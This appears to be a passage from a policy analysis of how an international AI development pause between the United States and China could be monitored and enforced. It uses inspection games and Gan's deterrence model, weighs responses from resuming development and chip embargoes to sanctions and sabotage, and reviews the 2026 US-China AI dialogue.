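| Verifier stays away | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |

If the verifier always inspected, the state would comply and the visits would be a waste of money. If the verifier then stopped, the state would cheat. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides choose at random. The verifier inspects with the probability p that leaves the state indifferent between cheating and complying:

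−6p + 4(1 − p) = 0, so p = 40%

The state cheats with the probability q that leaves the verifier indifferent between inspecting and staying away:

−1 − 2q = −10q, so q = 12.5%

In this game, doubling the penalty from 6 to 12 would let the verifier inspect in 25% of months instead of 40%. The state would still cheat 12.5% of the time, because its probability of cheating, q, depends only on the verifier's payoffs. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve q.

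The verifier does much better if it can commit in advance to an inspection rate, as Michael Maschler showed in 1966. If it announces that it will inspect slightly more than 40% of the time, and the state believes this, the state does best to comply every month. The verifier's average loss falls from 1.25 to about 0.4. A treaty could provide this commitment by guaranteeing the inspectors' budget and choosing inspection dates at random.

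In Dresher's own game, the state can also count the visits. Suppose the inspectors may visit once in two months, and the penalty for a detected breach equals the gain from an undetected one. They should visit in the first month with a probability of one in three. If the probability were higher, the state would do better to wait until the second month and cheat if the inspectors had already visited. A state could exploit an annual quota of inspections in the same way, so a small, constant chance of a visit every day is probably better.

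These games barely model what happens after inspectors find a breach. The penalty is a number in the payoff table, and no player has to decide whether to impose it.

### When cheating pays in Gan's model

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a working paper from November, models that decision for two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. One is six months ahead of the other. Both stop improving their AI models but continue safety research. Gan assigns a payoff to each of the four situations a country can end up in.

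| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps to the pause while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan calculates these payoffs from assumed values for surviving (1) and for controlling the outcome (4), the costs of development and delay, and the risk of a catastrophe. The risk is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. If both pause, each can expect half the control, so the payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan acknowledges that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, so the results are illustrations rather than estimates.

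If the monitors discover a secret programme in time, the other country resumes development, both race, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let m be the monitoring intensity, meaning the average number of findings per month while a breach is going on, and let w be the response window in months. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

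which is the same as

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

The temptation to cheat, written as ξ (xi), rises with the payoff from a successful breach and falls as cooperation becomes more valuable.

With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, the monitors would take about 31 months on average to discover a breach, and would have only a 32% chance of discovering it within the window. This is just enough to deter the country, because a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average out at the 2.5 it gets by complying.

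This standard should be easy to meet for a building with a power meter, if real meters work nearly as well as the simulated one. But it applies to the whole country, including buildings the verifier doesn't know about, where the verifier may have to rely on satellites and informants. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, so an alarm that is as likely to be false as true would not count.

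Monitoring that is enough to deter a breach also wouldn't reliably stop one. If a government cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, it would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, six times as much monitoring. Gan shows that an agreement could hold if both countries expected it to, but the model doesn't predict that they will cooperate. If each expects the other to race, each does better to race, since it gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from keeping to the pause alone.

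Gan assumes the secret programme runs at the follower's full normal speed, which would be difficult to hide. A programme confined to a single building with 10,000 chips would advance more slowly, leaving the rival more time, but would be harder to find. It might break a training limit within days, whereas Gan's window closes only when the follower catches up with the leader.

### Why growing compute shortens an agreement

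Monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. In the example, each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 minus 1.0). Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 units of payoff for each finding per month, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.0556 findings per month. With that much monitoring, the window has to be at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

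At the start, the follower is six months behind the leader. It would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. Gan takes both figures, which are judgements, from Lifland and colleagues' proposals for pacing the American frontier.

The pause stops model development but does not limit the supply of chips. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more of it and catches up faster.

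| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth to either country, even though the gap between their models has not changed since the first day. By month 24, each country would have 0.7 left after paying for the monitoring, less than the 1.0 it could get by racing.

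How long the agreement could last depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. The agreement would last only until month 10.9 if there were a two-month delay in restarting development, or if computing power doubled every three months. If the leader could expect 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement would hold only until month 2.9.

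Agreements between near equals are the hardest to sustain. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast for the United States and China. The finding that the window shrinks is better supported, since it holds in every variation Gan tried that had a window to begin with.

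The follower may also gain little from catching up, although Gan treats being overtaken as the loss of the leader's position. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader is still first to build AI that outperforms human scientists, because it restarts on schedule after three years and has much more computing power. Such a breach is worth attempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a military crisis.

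Negotiators could write some of the remedies into the agreement. A rule that inspectors must discover breaches within a year suits the start of the pause, but at month 12 the follower needs only 8.6 months, so the deadline should get shorter as the pause goes on. The parties could also commit to equal safety research. In Gan's example, this makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, and extends the agreement to month 25.5.

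The most direct remedy is to stop the growth in computing power. Two of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production. In Gan's model, a cap that kept the follower's computing power constant would stop the window from shrinking. In practice, better algorithms would still shorten it unless the parties restricted research as well. This matters for long agreements such as Plan A, in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a five-year pause from 2035.

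### Four ways to respond

In Gan's model, the only response to a breach is to resume development. Governments have other options, and the table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Response | How soon it would take effect | Would the other state do it? | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Weeks to months | Probably, unless it fears the race more than losing it | A new race, but no direct attack |
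| Cutting off chips and equipment | Months to years, or minutes for rented chips | Probably, if it still supplies any | Trade retaliation |
| Economic sanctions | Months to years | Against a small state, yes; against a major trading partner, less likely | Trade retaliation, possibly severe |
| Sabotage or force | Hours to weeks, if prepared | Secret sabotage, quite possibly; an open attack on a nuclear power, probably not | Severe, up to war |

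### Resuming development

A state can punish a breach by resuming its own development, which requires no court, allies or access to the other side's territory. Doing so also removes the advantage the cheating state hoped to gain. In Gan's example, the threat is credible because racing has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting only 0.6.

The risks in that example are mild, however. In the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, compared with only 2.3% for a three-year mutual pause. When Gan puts those figures into the game, the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research eventually lowers the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

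Lower risks don't solve this problem. If a race carried a 28% risk, the leader would be willing to restart it from the first day, but avoiding it would be worth much less. At the original cost, the two countries would stop paying for monitoring almost at once. An agreement that relies solely on the threat to resume the race therefore works only if the race is dangerous enough that both countries will pay to avoid it, but not so dangerous that the leader would refuse to restart it.

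A limited response might be a more believable threat. While inspectors tried to end the breach, the agreement could let the injured state train up to the level the cheating state had probably reached, but no further. This would be less risky than a full race and would still remove most of what the cheating state had gained.

To respond quickly, a state has to keep its researchers, data and chips ready throughout the pause. Its rival might mistake these preparations for the start of a breach. The parties should therefore agree in advance on which preparations are allowed, and let inspectors see them.

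### Cutting off chips and equipment

A supplier can stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to a state that has cheated. But this can't stop the training run that prompted the cut-off, because the 10,000 H100s already in the data centre would keep running.

A chip embargo would also do little to slow the country as a whole within the window. Gan estimates that the follower's catch-up time would rise from 12 months to 13.3 if its research capacity grew half as fast, to 13.5 if its research speed fell by a quarter, and to 14.9 if it learned from the leader at half the rate. If these figures are roughly right, better protection of algorithms would delay the follower longer than a chip embargo would, and both work better if in place before the breach.

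A supplier also can't deter a state by threatening to withhold chips it already withholds. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, and that China has ordered few of them while it builds its own industry. On 16 November, the United States announced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres in those countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

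To regain this leverage, the United States would have to sell China more chips while China complied, but those chips would leave less time to respond if China cheated. Renting out computing power would provide better leverage than selling chips, since the chips never leave the owner's control. However, the November rule restricts this kind of access, and China may not want to depend on data centres that a rival can switch off.

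The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025), which Barnett's analysis builds on, includes several measures of this type. Koopmanschap and Barten list export controls on chips and factory equipment, and restrictions on cloud access for countries outside the agreement. If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the draft also requires the chips to be switched off while inspectors continuously check that they stay off. This could stop a suspicious training run within a day, before anyone has proved a breach. It only works if the suspected state cooperates, but the other parties would at least learn something from a refusal.

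Four of the eight sets of proposals also include switches that could disable chips. The switches would act fastest, if states agreed to install them.

### Economic sanctions

Barnett suggests that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few states that refused to cooperate. This is plausible for a small country that wants to trade with both the United States and China. But pressure tends to work slowly, and some governments put up with it for decades. North Korea has kept enlarging its nuclear arsenal under UN sanctions.

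Sanctions between the United States and China, the two largest economies, would hurt both. The two countries have been negotiating mutual tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, and their trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If a finding about a data centre were disputed, a government's exporters would press it to accept the other side's explanation.

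An agreement can make sanctions more credible by arranging them in advance. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed a party to restore UN sanctions through a process of about 30 days that the other powers couldn't veto. An AI agreement could copy this by requiring a vote to stop sanctions rather than to start them. But the example building could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in those 30 days, so sanctions would work better as a lasting penalty for cheating, or as pressure to let inspectors in, than as a way to interrupt a run.

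### Sabotage and force

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no agreement. It is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state has a strong reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if it believes the project could give the rival lasting dominance, and AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. If every major power expects its own project to be attacked, none has much reason to begin one.

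*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that, by default, states may restrain each other's AI development through the threat of sabotage. It describes attacks of increasing severity, from cyberattacks and the secret corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. Earlier examples of sabotage include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied attacks on Germany's during the Second World War. Such deterrence would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

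The main attraction of a cyberattack is speed, since one prepared in advance could corrupt a training run while it was still going on. The threat of secret sabotage is also more credible than the threat of an air strike, because a government can deny responsibility and leave the other side a way to avoid retaliating.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that this deterrence may not last. Progress in AI could improve surveillance and make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

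Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, much as Cold War analysts described nuclear deterrence without recommending nuclear war. They add that MAIM, if carefully maintained, can discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation.

This fairly answers the accusation of warmongering, but it doesn't remove the instability. The deterrent lasts only while AI projects stay vulnerable to sabotage, and their owners have good reasons to protect them. Securing a model's weights against thieves also makes them harder for saboteurs to reach. To preserve the deterrent, states would have to agree to leave their most valuable laboratories exposed, which seems unlikely.

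The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas an alarm about hidden training may well be false. A government that attacked after one alarm could destroy a data centre that had broken no rules. Large training runs also crash regularly, and a nervous government might blame a rival for an ordinary fault in its own run.

An attack also has to come before the training run ends. Barnett points out that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can then run on a cluster of only a few. Once someone has copied the weights to such a cluster, bombing the data centre would destroy the training chips but not the model.

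Barnett thinks that enforcing a ban might in extreme cases require military force, as with the most drastic efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Leaders might be unwilling to commit to this, which would weaken deterrence. Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be willing to enforce the rules. This is reasonable for a strike on an isolated data centre in a weak state, but much less convincing if the data centre belongs to a nuclear power, because leaders would have to weigh the danger of the model against the danger of a nuclear war.

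### What inspections give away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. To check a data centre, for example, inspectors need to know where it is, how it gets its power and cooling, and how its network connects to the outside, which is information a saboteur would also want.

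An agreement enforced by sabotage gives states a reason to hide the data centres that inspectors need to see. Declaring a data centre is much less dangerous if other states have agreed to respond to a breach by resuming development or stopping chip deliveries.

Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the danger of exposing secrets. Including that danger would make agreement harder. In the example, the two countries will sign only if monitoring costs no more than about 47 units for every finding a month. The assumed cost is 27, so they would not sign if the exposure of secrets raised it by more than about three quarters.

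The START treaties give some reason for optimism because, as Barnett notes, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But someone who re-runs a training segment may see code and data that a rival could use at once, while an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build a better one. The hashes and pass-or-fail results described earlier would reduce this risk, although they wouldn't hide the data centre's location. For the most sensitive military sites, Barnett suggests that satellite images, power infrastructure and supply records could partly replace visits.

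### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have no agreement to limit AI training. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the terms, which match closely apart from the name. Neither mentions inspections, penalties or limits on training.

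Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of US-China AI talks in September, and the two sides set the next for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said before the first round that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If they came to trust the same tests, they could more easily agree on which models were dangerous enough to restrict.

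To prepare for the incident channel, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, says Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides potential incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A secret training run that goes as planned is neither, so it might never be raised through the channel. Still, a verifier could use a working channel to urgently request an explanation, and a government could use it to report that one of its companies had broken the rules without its knowledge.

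Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's official news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An oral understanding like this gives inspectors no definite rule to check, and each side can later describe it differently.

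Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's report on the channel, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations currently allow. The United States is ahead in AI, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Gan's model, agreements in this situation need the most monitoring and last the shortest time.

Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce were left for that meeting.
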